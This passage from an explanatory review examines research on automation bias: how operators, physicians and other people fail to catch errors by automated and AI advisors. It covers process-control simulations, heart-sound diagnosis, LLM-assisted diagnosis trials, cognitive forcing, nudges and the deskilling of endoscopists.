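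1. A red alarm comes on and a clock starts.
2. The automated aid displays a diagnosis, such as a leaking valve.
3. The operator can check the diagnosis by clicking on a tank, a flow meter or a graph. Each click shows her the reading for ten seconds. Otherwise it stays out of sight.
4. She sends a repair order, which can follow the diagnosis or depart from it.
5. The repair takes 60 seconds. If the order was right, the alarm turns green. If it was wrong, the alarm stays red and she has to try again.

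Throughout, she also has to record the carbon dioxide level every minute and click on an icon that appears about twice a minute. Two to four readings are enough to confirm or refute most diagnoses. For the most complex faults, she must also try a control and watch what happens. The software logs every click, so the researchers could compare the readings each operator opened with the ones she needed.

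In the first experiment, 56 engineering students learned the system in a four-and-a-half-hour session and passed a test on its faults. Fourteen then worked without an aid, and the other 42 used one of three versions of it. The simplest gave only a diagnosis, the second added a list of steps to take, and the third carried out those steps once the operator confirmed. The researchers told the students who had the aid that it was highly but not perfectly reliable and warned them to check every diagnosis. The aid diagnosed the first 18 faults correctly and misdiagnosed the next one.

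Eighteen of the 42 aided operators (43%) accepted the false diagnosis. Of the 14 who faced the same fault without an aid, 13 identified it correctly, so students with this training could diagnose the fault from the raw data. The three versions of the aid did not differ significantly in how many operators they misled.

The aid was useful the rest of the time, as in Skitka's experiment. Operators with the aid correctly diagnosed nearly 100% of the ordinary faults, compared with 91% for those who worked alone, and they were faster.

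### Looking without recognising

Of the 18 operators who accepted the false diagnosis, 11 had opened all the readings they needed and seven had not. Even if complete checks had led all seven to reject the diagnosis, the other 11 (26% of the 42 aided operators) would still have accepted it, although the readings plainly contradicted it. Only one of the 14 unaided operators (7%) got that fault wrong.

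The log also showed that operators who caught the error spent longer on each reading than they had when the aid was right, presumably because something did not fit, while those who missed it spent the same time as usual. The two groups had not differed during the earlier, correct diagnoses, so the operators who caught the error were not simply slower readers. Manzey and colleagues compare missing the error to inattentional blindness, in which people fail to notice something in plain view because their attention is elsewhere.

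To test this explanation, they ran a second experiment with 88 engineering students and the most automated version of the aid. They stopped the simulation as soon as each student had accepted or rejected the false diagnosis, then asked the student what the readings had been. Eleven students accepted the diagnosis. Six had not opened all the readings they needed to check it. The other five had, but four of them could not correctly report what they had seen.

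Three of the four said that the nitrogen flow had been normal. It had been much too low, but the false diagnosis would have led them to expect a normal flow. Like the pilots who remembered cues that had never been there, they seem to have inferred the evidence from the conclusion. Only one of the 11 followed the aid knowing that the readings contradicted it, and he could not give a clear reason. Of the 77 students who caught the error, only four had gaps in what they remembered.

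Five people are too few to establish how common this is. The four might also have read the values correctly and then forgotten them, although the questions came immediately and the timing data from the first experiment suggest otherwise. Manzey and colleagues also cite some evidence from the cockpit. In an eye-tracking study by Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens, pilots looked at the display showing their flight computer's mode and then acted as if they had not seen it.

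Operators who do not look at the readings need a different remedy from those who look but miss what the readings show. If operators do not look, their employer can make the readings easier to reach, allow more time, or lock the "accept" button until they have opened the data. These measures do not help an operator who opens the right reading and sees what the diagnosis has led her to expect. Cognitive forcing might help her, because she would read the data before seeing the diagnosis. In the first Berlin experiment, an auditor relying only on the click log would have certified 11 of the 18 wrong decisions as properly checked.

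Operators who recognised the contradiction nearly always acted on it, so lack of confidence in their own reading was a minor problem here. This result may depend on the kind of evidence. A flow rate is either normal or not, and these students had just spent hours learning the difference, whereas a faint shadow on a scan leaves more room for self-doubt.

### How experience with the aid changed the checking

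In the first Berlin experiment, operators opened fewer readings as the aid kept being right, but they mostly skipped readings that were useful without being necessary. They still opened about 93% of the necessary ones. Their checking was efficient and gave no outward sign that many of them would later miss the aid's error.

The effort needed to check a diagnosis mattered more. Operators completed almost 98% of the necessary steps when two readings were enough, but 91% for the most complex faults, where those with the most automated aid skipped the most steps. They usually opened the readings but didn't take the control actions needed to distinguish two similar faults.

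The second experiment tested the effect of experience directly. The aid made five correct diagnoses for half the students and 20 for the other half before the false one at the end. Within each half, some students had also met a false diagnosis at the very start. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, in *Misuse of automation*, give the same results in a shorter report. Students who accepted the final false diagnosis were distributed as follows:

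| | After 5 correct diagnoses | After 20 correct diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| No earlier failure | 6 of 22 | 3 of 22 |
| One earlier failure | 0 of 22 | 2 of 22 |

Students who had seen one earlier failure were much less likely to accept the false diagnosis (2 of 44) than students who had not (9 of 44). The number of correct diagnoses made no significant difference, although Parasuraman and Manzey's model implies that a longer run of success should make people more careless. The longest run in this experiment lasted about two hours, whereas a real operator might see the same system work for years, so the results can't show the effect of a run that long.

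The students' trust in the aid fell sharply after the early failure and took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover. As their trust returned, they kept opening 97% of the necessary readings, compared with 92% among students who had seen no failure. A manager therefore cannot reliably judge whether staff are checking the system from how much they say they trust it.

These results support the claim that a supervisor who has caught one bad error will be warier afterwards. They also support the EDPS's proposal to use failures in training, at least if trainees experience the failure themselves, as these students did. But the simulation gave unusually good feedback. The alarm stayed red after a wrong repair, so the students soon learned that something had gone wrong. A recruiter who rejects a good applicant on bad advice may never find out that the advice was wrong.

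No single error rate from these experiments applies to a workplace. Reichenbach and colleagues report that between 20% and 75% of participants in earlier studies with the same task accepted a false diagnosis. The students in the second experiment also had to pass a 45-minute practical test to take part, which may be one reason they did better than those in the first.

### What happens when designers add the raw data

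The Berlin operators had to fetch their readings. A designer might instead show the raw data next to every piece of advice and expect people to catch more errors. Short (2026) tested this in two experiments with 208 and 163 participants, reported in *Weather Forecasting Automation Error Type, Reliability, and Transparency Affect Use*, a master's thesis at Colorado State University. Participants decided whether to close a school the next day, with instructions to close it if at least six inches of snow would fall. An automated forecast predicted the snowfall in inches, and following it led to the right decision either 70% or 90% of the time.

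Each participant saw some forecasts with the raw data behind them and others without it. Coloured icons showed whether the temperature, humidity and air pressure favoured heavy snow, and a map showed whether the wind was carrying the storm towards the school. The more of these four signs pointed to snow, the more snow the participant should have expected.

In the first experiment, the raw data always agreed with the forecast, even when the forecast was wrong, so checking the data could not expose an error. The errors represented the ordinary unpredictability of weather, where every sign pointed to heavy snow and then less fell. With the raw data, participants still trusted the forecasts more, by roughly half a point on a six-point scale, and made slightly less accurate decisions.

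The loss of accuracy may come partly from the study's design, because the forecasts with and without raw data used different sequences of snowfall. At 90% reliability, each sequence contained two forecasts of exactly six inches, the borderline case that participants trusted least. Both were correct in the sequence with raw data, but one was wrong in the sequence without it, so a participant who ignored both forecasts would have made two mistakes with raw data and only one without. The rise in trust is harder to explain this way, and it is a warning to designers that data that only repeat the advisor's conclusion can make people more confident without giving them any way to find its errors.

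In the second experiment the raw data matched the snow that fell, so a participant who understood the signs could in principle have caught the forecast's mistakes. Participants followed the forecasts less often when they could see the data, mainly when the forecasts were 70% reliable. But they were no more accurate, because they did not go against the forecast often enough when it was wrong. Several said the icons were confusing, and Short concludes that many did not read them as intended.

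Short had no group that worked from the raw data alone, so it is unclear whether its participants could read the signs, as 13 of the 14 unaided operators in Berlin could. The forecast may have distracted them from good evidence, or they may have been unable to interpret that evidence. In both experiments, about four in five participants preferred the version with raw data, and more than half wrongly believed that its forecasts were more accurate.

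Designers also have to decide how far to condense the data. Kupfer and colleagues gave 93 participants, most of them psychology students, a dashboard that rated ten applicants for a job. The participants had up to ten minutes to choose the best five, and then did the same for a second job. The researchers planted three errors for each job. The software overrated two applicants who lacked an essential qualification and underrated one whose academic title it failed to recognise. Participants could discover the errors only by clicking from the overview to an applicant's own page.

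Some participants saw a single percentage for each applicant on the overview, while others saw separate ratings for education, abilities and personality. Those with the single percentage spent less time on the overview, which is partly why Kupfer and colleagues recommend less condensed data. But the shorter time does not by itself mean that they checked less, because one number takes less time to read than three ratings.

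The study also tested two kinds of instruction. One group read that European data protection law made them responsible for verifying the software's assessment and that they would have to explain their choices. They checked no more than the control group. Another group read that similar systems had made errors and that they should check all the relevant information. For the first job, this group opened an average of 15 detailed pages about the applicants, compared with 8 in the control group.

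The extra checking did not lead to significantly better selections. Participants who checked more tended to choose better, but the control group was already picking more than four of the five right applicants, so the warning had little room to improve the results. The warning did lead participants to rate the quality of their own decisions higher, at 4.26 on a five-point scale compared with 3.72 in the control group.

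## Physicians who examine the evidence themselves while the AI fails

In the Berlin experiments, operators who noticed that a reading contradicted the aid nearly always overrode the aid. Doctors often work with evidence, such as a faint heart murmur or symptoms that fit several diseases, that is less clear-cut than a flow rate. A doctor can examine that evidence herself, reach the right answer, and then give it up because the AI disagrees.

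### Forty heart recordings and an AI that got worse

In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when an AI advisor breaks down in stages. Their 48 participants were 18 final-year medical students, 19 junior doctors still working under supervision and 11 experienced physicians. Each listened to 40 heartbeat recordings through headphones and classified them as normal or abnormal, where "abnormal" meant a murmur or a similar sound of disturbed blood flow. Participants could replay each recording as often as they liked and see two graphs of the sound on the screen.

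The AI's advice was also a single word, "normal" or "abnormal". The researchers edited its answers by hand to control how often it was wrong. They told participants that the system had been 96% accurate in validation tests. In the experiment it was right on nine of the first ten recordings, six of the next ten, five of the ten after that and none of the last ten.

With the AI's help, participants classified 81% of the recordings correctly in the first block of ten and 58% in the last. The recordings had not become harder. Half the participants had to give an answer before they saw the AI's, and the accuracy of those first answers did not change significantly from block to block. In each of the last three blocks, accuracy with the AI's help was below this unassisted baseline.

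The AI was wrong about every recording in the last block, and each recording had only two possible answers, so every correct answer was an override. Participants gave 480 answers in that block, going against the AI in 280 and agreeing with it in 200.

Afterwards, only six of the 48 participants (12.5%) mentioned without prompting that the AI had got worse. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, 18 (37.5%) said it had become less reliable. The other 30 did not report a decline, although they had just received ten wrong answers in a row.

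The last block is hard to interpret because the researchers also paired each sound with graphs from a different recording, intending this as an extra sign that the system was malfunctioning. They cannot say how much of the poor performance came from the AI's wrong answers and how much from the mismatch. Participants who relied on the graphs were using graphs from the wrong recording, so they lacked fully independent access to the raw data in that block. The second and third blocks are clearer evidence, since the sounds and graphs matched and assisted performance still fell below the baseline.

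The blocks always came in the same order, so tiredness could have contributed to the results, but only if it didn't affect the participants' first answers. Nearly half the participants had no professional experience. Experience made no difference to the results, but with only 11 experienced physicians, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. Participants had no patient to examine. In a clinic, a doctor might notice breathlessness or an odd blood pressure that revealed the AI's mistake, but she would have less time and more distractions. A real malfunction could be subtler than a fall to 0%, or could come and go.

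### Why participants doubted themselves before they doubted the AI

Participants rated their confidence in their answers and their trust in the AI on five-point scales. In the group that answered first, confidence in those first answers had fallen significantly by the third block, although the answers were as accurate as before. Trust in the AI did not fall significantly until the fourth block. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that the advertised accuracy of 96% led participants to question their own judgement instead of the system.

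Deferring to the AI can be sensible for a participant who believes the researchers' statement that it is 96% accurate. Suppose she gets 80% of recordings right on her own and her errors are unrelated to the AI's. Over 1,000 recordings, she should expect 192 where only the AI is right and 32 where only she is. The AI would then be right in 192 of their 224 disagreements, or 86%, so she should usually defer to it.

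The number of disagreements could have warned her. She would expect to disagree with the AI on about two in every ten recordings. At the AI's real accuracy, she would have disagreed with it two or three times in the first block, about four in the second, five in the third and eight in the last. But she could not tell from a disagreement who was wrong, and Schlicker and colleagues describe no step at which participants learned the correct answer. If she thinks the system is 96% accurate, she may explain repeated disagreements by deciding that the recordings have got harder or that her ears are tired. The operators in Berlin could tell when a repair was wrong because the alarm stayed red.

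The difference in timing may also be partly due to how trust and confidence were measured. Participants rated their confidence for every recording but their trust only after every fifth, and the trust ratings varied much more between people, which makes a decline in trust harder to detect. Between the first block and the last, average trust and average confidence in the final answers fell by similar amounts (0.37 and 0.35 points). Schlicker and colleagues call their own explanation tentative.

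### Whether recording a judgement first helps

The group that answered before seeing the advice was included to test cognitive forcing. The technique should help because a supervisor who must commit to an answer has to look at the raw data, and she does so before the advice can influence what she sees.

Cognitive forcing didn't help. In the last block, participants who had to answer before seeing the AI's answer got 52% of the recordings right, compared with 65% for those who saw it from the start. The AI was always wrong in that block, so following it could never correct a mistake. The forced group fell below its own baseline because participants listened to recordings, classified them correctly, and then switched to the AI's wrong answers.

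The 12.5-point difference could plausibly be due to chance, since each group had 24 people whose scores varied widely, and the standard error of the difference is about 7 points. It therefore does not establish that cognitive forcing is harmful. The firmer conclusion is that making people examine the evidence first did not reliably make them stand by what they had found.

Better evidence for the technique comes from *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021). The paper starts from the idea that people rarely analyse each recommendation and instead decide whether to follow an AI based on a general impression of its competence. Interrupting this habit should make them think about each case. The researchers showed 199 online participants photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. Some participants had to decide before seeing a simulated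 AI's suggestion, some had to wait 30 seconds for it, and some saw it only if they clicked a button.

Together, these three designs reduced over-reliance on wrong suggestions compared with showing the suggestion and an explanation straight away, but people still followed wrong suggestions on meals where they would have done better without the AI. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that worked best, and those who enjoy mental effort benefited most. An employer who introduces cognitive forcing will therefore probably get complaints, and the staff who most dislike checking will probably benefit least.

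Unlike the physicians in the heart study, the meal participants received reasons for the AI's output. Someone who had just chosen the rice could see that the AI had not recognised any rice on the plate. The physicians saw only the word "normal" or "abnormal", so they could only work out why the AI's answer differed from theirs by listening again.

Lower reliance can also mean that people reject good advice. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, had 19 veterinary radiologists look for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Those who recorded a provisional reading before seeing the AI's agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong, and rarely changed their reading when the AI's differed. They were also less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the AI. Recording a reading first did not lengthen the task. But the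 AI was more accurate than the radiologists, so those who relied on it less also rejected some correct advice.

The largest recent study of this question in doctors is Xu, Hu and colleagues' *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (2025), which *Nature Medicine* published in revised form in August 2026. In the study, 153 primary care physicians diagnosed skin conditions from photographs. Seeing the AI's suggestion first tended to make them defer to it more, especially when it came with an explanation written by a language model. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from the lead author's department, Columbia DBMI, concludes that doctors' ability to catch AI errors depends on thinking for themselves first.

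The results give that conclusion only modest support. The physicians' final accuracy did not depend on whether they or the AI went first. Xu and colleagues also call a participant "deferential" if she was right only on cases where the AI was right, but a physician who knows little dermatology fits that description without deferring to anyone. Without the AI, the physicians' first diagnosis was correct only 11.5% of the time. This low baseline also weakens the study's more reassuring finding, that wrong suggestions hardly reduced the physicians' accuracy, because they had few correct answers to lose.

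In a summary of the research, *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes a less encouraging case, in which three cognitive forcing techniques failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations on 373 people judging psychiatric patients' risk of violence. Cognitive forcing seems to make people more independent of the AI fairly often. Whether this makes them more accurate depends on how well they can read the evidence and whether the AI is wrong often enough to justify the extra resistance. Cognitive forcing may also help doctors keep their skills.

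### Case notes and a partly wrong chatbot

A chatbot's diagnosis from written notes gives the doctor more to check than a one-word verdict. A research group at the Lahore University of Management Sciences in Pakistan ran two randomised trials of this kind of advice. In the first, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictional patients from case notes. All had completed a 20-hour AI course that covered how to evaluate a chatbot's output critically.

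Every physician could consult ordinary medical references and recommendations from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. For half of the physicians, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six patients. According to the trial's registry entry, Lahore University of Management Sciences' *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, the errors were subtle, but trained doctors should have been able to identify them.

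Physicians who received AI advice containing errors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for those who received unaltered advice. After adjusting for other factors, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The preferred diagnosis was right in 76.1% of cases among physicians who received the erroneous advice, compared with 90.5% in the other group.

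These averages probably understate the harm from an error that a physician actually read. Only half the recommendations in the first group were faulty. If the two groups did equally well on the three patients whose recommendations were sound, the unadjusted gap on the other three would be about 23 points. Consulting the chatbot was also optional, and NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of participants in both groups did so.

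However, the trial had no group working without the chatbot. Physicians given bad advice were exposed to errors and also lost the benefit of good advice on three patients, and the trial cannot separate the two effects. It shows that wrong advice leads to worse diagnoses than right advice, even among physicians with AI training and the full notes, but not that these physicians did worse than they would have done alone.

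*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports the second trial, which tested a remedy. The trial gave 72 physicians trained in AI six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors in three. This time both groups received the faulty advice, but one group also saw two nudges, which are small changes to the display that steer attention without restricting choices. The first nudge was ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, and the second was a traffic light beside each recommendation.

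In the second trial, the light's color depended on how three language models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1, rated their confidence in the recommendation, according to Lahore University of Management Sciences' registry entry. The light was red if their average confidence was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was higher but below 100%, and green only if all three models rated their confidence at 100%.

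The group with the nudges scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). That is a useful gain for a simple change to a screen, though the interval includes very small gains. The trial cannot separate the effect of the traffic light from that of the accuracy figure. It had no group without advice either, so it cannot show how close the nudges brought the physicians to their unassisted baseline.

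The traffic light helps with the second of the five conditions, getting the supervisor to look, by showing her which recommendations to examine. But it is itself an AI advisor and can fail. GPT-5.1, one of the three models that rated the advice, had also supplied it. Researchers had inserted the errors in the trial, so GPT-5.1 had no particular reason to rate them highly. It might rate its own mistakes much higher, and models from other companies may share some of those mistakes, so the light could be green when the physician most needs a warning.

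### Citations that seem to support a wrong answer

Many medical chatbots now cite passages from guidelines and textbooks so that doctors can check their answers. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies et al., 2026) tested this by giving 46 physicians who work in dermatology an AI advisor called CORA. Each physician answered 16 multiple-choice questions. On each question, they chose an answer, saw CORA's answer with the passages it cited, judged whether each passage supported that answer, and then kept or changed their own. Every physician therefore went through cognitive forcing (answering before seeing the AI's answer) and also had to read the evidence.

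The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. In 48 cases, a physician started with the right answer and CORA gave a wrong one. Physicians kept their answer in 31 of these cases (64.6%). They kept it in 23 of the 25 cases where they thought none of the passages supported CORA's answer, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought at least one did.

A passage can be about the right disease or drug without containing the fact that would settle the question, and the physicians could not reliably tell when that fact was missing. They also lacked independent access to the evidence, because CORA, the system that had got the answer wrong, chose the passages they read. A doctor who opened the guideline herself might have found the paragraph that contradicted CORA.

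There were only 23 cases, and Chanda and colleagues did not assign supportive and unsupportive citations at random. A physician who was already unsure of her answer may have been more likely both to see a passage as supportive and to change her mind. An experiment that deliberately varied the citations might find a smaller gap than the one between 92% and 35%.

### The objection that human advice does the same harm

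Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu argue, against a common conclusion from trials like the first one in Lahore, that the harm from wrong advice is not peculiar to AI, because wrong advice from a human colleague also misleads doctors. They therefore say that telling doctors to be sceptical of everything an AI suggests is the wrong remedy.

*Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology* cites an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which inaccurate advice reduced physicians' accuracy whether it was labeled as coming from an AI or a radiologist. In *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?* (2021), dermatologists decided whether to biopsy a skin lesion and then received advice. Their accuracy rose from about 68% to 74% under either label.

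Doctors may be more suspicious of an AI than of a colleague. In breast screening, two readers often examine each mammogram in turn. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* reports that when the first reading was wrong, second readers had about twice the odds of reaching the right decision if that reading came from an AI rather than a person. Final accuracy was still lower with the AI (80.8% against 85.0%) because the AI raised more false alarms.

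If the physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study had ignored CORA altogether, they would have avoided 23 changes from a right answer to a wrong one but lost 110 from wrong to right. They were arguably too sceptical already. In 61 cases they kept a wrong answer although CORA had given the right one, compared with 17 in which they gave up a right answer when CORA was wrong. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 57 studies, likewise found that some clinicians trusted AI too little and others trusted it too much.

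The objection is a good argument against a policy of distrusting AI, but it gives less support to the claim that a doctor with the raw data will catch a failing advisor. If she also misses her colleagues' errors, that is further evidence that she is an unreliable check. A faulty update to an AI system can also give the same wrong advice in every hospital that uses it, whereas a mistaken colleague misleads only the few doctors who ask him.

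Experience helps physicians catch an AI's mistakes, but even very experienced ones can miss many. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists examined mammograms themselves and rated them with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

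### Two standards of success

Researchers judge a human check on an AI by whether the supervisor and the AI together do better than the AI alone, or by whether they do no worse than the supervisor alone. The same results can meet one standard and fail the other.

In the first block of the heart study, participants failed the first standard. They scored 81% with an AI that was 90% accurate, so the patients would have been better off if nobody had overridden it. In the other three blocks, participants beat the AI but failed the second standard because they scored below their own unassisted baseline. Chanda and colleagues' physicians met the second standard, doing much better with CORA than without it, but failed the first. They scored 82.6%, while CORA's own accuracy was about 88% on the 192 questions that three physicians had rated.

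The first standard becomes easier to pass as the AI gets worse. A supervisor passes by rejecting just one recommendation from an AI that is always wrong, but she can fail with an excellent AI if she relies slightly too often on her own judgment. An August 2026 essay in *JAMA* goes further, according to Medical Economics, arguing that where AI alone is consistently better than humans alone, it is also better than the two together, so a supervising physician could make care worse.

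That argument depends on how often the AI fails. In the heart study, human involvement lowered accuracy by about 9 percentage points when the AI was working well and raised it by 58 when the AI had failed completely. If an AI were always in one of those two states, keeping the human would raise average accuracy only if the AI had failed in more than about 13% of cases. Few hospitals would keep using a system that failed that often. But this calculation weights all errors equally, and a missed heart defect usually does more harm than an unnecessary referral.

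The second standard is closer to what defenders of AI advisors promise when they say that the supervisor can, at worst, ignore bad advice. *Human-AI Dyads Need New Evaluation Models* summarises an article by Rodman and Zwaan (2026), who propose a slightly stricter version in which clinician and AI together must do better than human reasoning alone. Either version needs separate figures for the cases in which the AI is wrong. CORA raised the physicians' average well above their baseline but also led some of them to abandon correct answers, which the average alone would have hidden.

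Schlicker and colleagues suggest that hospitals and developers share the job of detecting malfunctions, for instance with software that tracks changes in how many patients the AI classifies as ill. A hospital can see thousands of results, far more than one doctor sees. But this measure would not have revealed the worst failure in their experiment. The AI classified six recordings as abnormal in the first block, seven in the second, six in the third and five in the last. Five recordings in the last block really were abnormal, but the AI classified all of them as normal and five normal ones as abnormal. The hospital would have had to compare the AI's classifications with later diagnoses, such as those from an ultrasound of the heart, to notice the failure.

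## How reliance changes the data and the skill that the check needs

A hospital can look for a failing AI by comparing its output with what later happens to the patients. But doctors who follow the AI's advice treat some patients and not others, so the advice influences which outcomes they see, even though outcomes seem independent of the AI's predictions. Relying on an AI may also make doctors worse at examining the evidence themselves.

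### Physicians who saw every outcome

In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) tested whether physicians could discover from patients' outcomes that an AI's classification was false. In their first experiment, 105 doctors with an average of 13 years' experience imagined treating an invented disease with a drug still under development. Each doctor saw 60 fictional patients, one at a time. An AI had supposedly labelled 30 of them as highly sensitive to the drug and 30 as having low sensitivity. For each patient, the doctor decided whether to give the drug and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered.

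The labels were meaningless, since 70% of treated patients and 20% of untreated patients recovered in both groups. The doctors still treated 89% of the "high" group and 56% of the "low" group. Afterwards they rated the drug's effectiveness from 0 to 100, giving it 69.5 for the "high" group and 51 for the "low" group. The correct rating was 50 for both, because the drug raised the chance of recovery by 50 percentage points.

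The treatment and recovery rates imply that an average doctor saw roughly the following:

| | Labelled "high" | Labelled "low" |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 30 | 30 |
| Treated | 26.8 | 16.7 |
| Treated and recovered | 18.8 | 11.7 |
| Untreated and recovered | 0.6 | 2.7 |
| All recoveries | 19.4 | 14.4 |

A doctor who only counted recoveries would find about 19 in one group and 14 in the other, which seems to confirm the label. But the first group had more recoveries only because she had treated ten more patients in it. To see this, she would have to divide the number of treated patients who recovered by the number she treated, which gives 70% in both groups.

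The more closely a doctor follows such labels, the more accurate they appear. If she treated everyone in the "high" group and nobody in the "low" group, she would see 21 recoveries in the first and 6 in the second. With no treated patients in the "low" group, her records couldn't show that the drug worked for them too. She would lack independent access even though nobody hid or falsified an outcome, because by following the AI she had let its labels determine which outcomes she could observe.

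Even a doctor who calculated the recovery rates could not have been sure that the labels were wrong. With 27 treated patients in one group and 17 in the other, the standard error of the difference between the rates is about 14 percentage points. She could rule out a very large difference in sensitivity but not a moderate one. But chance does not explain the average result, because random variation would have favoured the label in some doctors' data and counted against it in others'.

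The mistake would have harmed patients. An average doctor left about 13 patients in the "low" group untreated, and treating them would have produced six or seven more recoveries.

Within that group, doctors who gave the drug more often also rated it as more effective (a correlation of 0.40). They may have judged it by the number of recoveries they had seen after giving it, but a doctor who already believed in the drug would also have given it more often. Vinas and colleagues found no significant effect of attitude to AI on how closely people followed the labels, though they had expected people who favoured AI to follow them more closely. An employer therefore could not safely assume that sceptical staff would catch the error.

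### A drug that did nothing

In the second experiment, 118 other doctors saw patients, 70% of whom recovered whether or not they got the drug. The doctors treated 78% of the "high" group and 37% of the "low" group. They rated the drug's effectiveness at 67.6 and 47.2 respectively, though the correct rating was zero for both.

These doctors had better evidence against the label. About 21 of the 30 patients in each group recovered whatever the doctor did, so total recoveries were about the same in both groups. The average doctor also saw about 13 untreated patients in the "low" group recover, which strongly suggested that the drug was unnecessary. But she saw about 16 patients recover after treatment in the "high" group and only 8 in the "low" group. People tend to credit a treatment with recoveries that would have happened anyway, which psychologists call a causal illusion, and they are especially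 prone to it when most patients recover.

The high ratings cannot be attributed entirely to the AI. No group of doctors worked without labels, so Vinas and colleagues cannot say how effective the drug would have seemed to unassisted doctors. The effect of the labels is the gap of about 20 points between the two groups. This effect may not be specific to AI, because their earlier experiments with anonymous internet users gave the same result even though participants were not told that the classification came from an AI.

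The task was also very artificial. The researchers recruited the doctors through an online survey platform and did not verify their profession. The doctors could not draw on knowledge of the disease or a patient's history, and the researchers did not tell them whether anyone had tested the classification. Physicians are trained to follow established classifications unless they have a strong reason not to, so some initial trust in the label was reasonable. Vinas and colleagues accept that they cannot fully separate bias from sensible deference, but they still find it worrying that 60 outcomes did so little to correct the doctors' ratings of the drug.

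A hospital could do better than a single doctor by pooling records. If all 105 doctors in the first experiment had combined their results, they would have had about 2,800 treated patients in one group and 1,750 in the other. The standard error would have fallen from 14 points to 1.4, making it obvious that the recovery rates were equal.

Real patients differ in more than their labels, so pooling alone might mislead a hospital. The hospital could also hide the label from doctors for a random sample of patients. In the first experiment, a doctor who didn't know the labels would probably have treated about the same share of both groups. If she had treated 60% of each group, 15 patients would have recovered in each, and a simple count would have given the right answer.

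### Polish endoscopists before and after AI

In a colonoscopy, a doctor called an endoscopist examines the bowel with a camera, looking mainly for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Detection software marks suspicious spots on her screen as she works. The usual measure of her performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which she finds at least one adenoma. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later.

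In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 endoscopists at four Polish centres. Each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged 27.6 years of experience. The centres introduced AI at the end of 2021 for a trial that used the software on some days and not on others. The main comparison used only examinations without AI, 795 from roughly the three months before its introduction and 648 from the three months after.

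The detection rate without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The drop remained statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. On days when the AI was on, the rate was 25.3%.

Before the AI was introduced, the doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of examinations. Afterwards, the same doctors found them in 22.4% of examinations without the AI and 25.3% with it. Comparing only the two later rates would suggest that the AI had improved detection, because it leaves out the higher original rate. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that earlier randomised trials may have exaggerated the benefit of AI in this way, if using it had already affected the doctors in their comparison groups.

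The same problem applies to the standard that a supervisor with an AI should do no worse than she would alone. If her performance without the AI is measured after she has become used to having it, that performance may be lower than it once was, which would make the standard easier to meet.

### What else could explain the fall

The study was observational, and AI was not the only thing that changed. Poland suspended its national colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which left the centres free to take more patients from their waiting lists. Examinations in the study rose from 795 before the AI was introduced to 1,382 afterwards. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), suggests that the heavier workload may have tired or hurried the doctors. However, the study excluded screening examinations,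 so the extra examinations may partly have replaced screening that the doctors were already doing. The researchers had no record of how long each doctor spent inspecting the bowel, which might have settled the question.

The patients changed too. Those in the later period were slightly younger, which would lower the detection rate, but more of them were men, which would raise it. The records did not give the reason for the examination for 37% of patients, so other differences could have gone unnoticed. The rate with the AI on is another reason for caution, because it was only 25.3%. A meta-analysis of randomised trials had found that AI raised detection by about 8 percentage points, which would suggest a rate well above 28.4%. Either the later patients had fewer adenomas to find, or the doctors searched less carefully even with the AI running, or this AI helped much less than usual.

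Regression to the mean is a weaker explanation, because it does not by itself explain why the rate fell at all four centres. It does fit the fact that the two centres that started highest fell most, since unusually high rates in one period tend to be followed by more ordinary ones. The rate fell by 15 points among the five women doctors and by 3 points among the 14 men, a drop too small to distinguish from chance.

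The missed growths may not have been the most dangerous ones. The average number of advanced adenomas per examination barely changed, and the doctors found six cancers before the AI was introduced and eight after. These numbers are too small to rule out a harmful change.

Osmani also doubts that a doctor could lose 27 years of skill in three months, and suggests that the doctors may just have changed their habits. Budzyń and colleagues cite an experiment in which people moved their eyes around the screen less when AI was marking polyps. An endoscopist who is used to waiting for the marker may still know what an adenoma looks like, but until she starts searching again, her patients are no better off than if she had forgotten.

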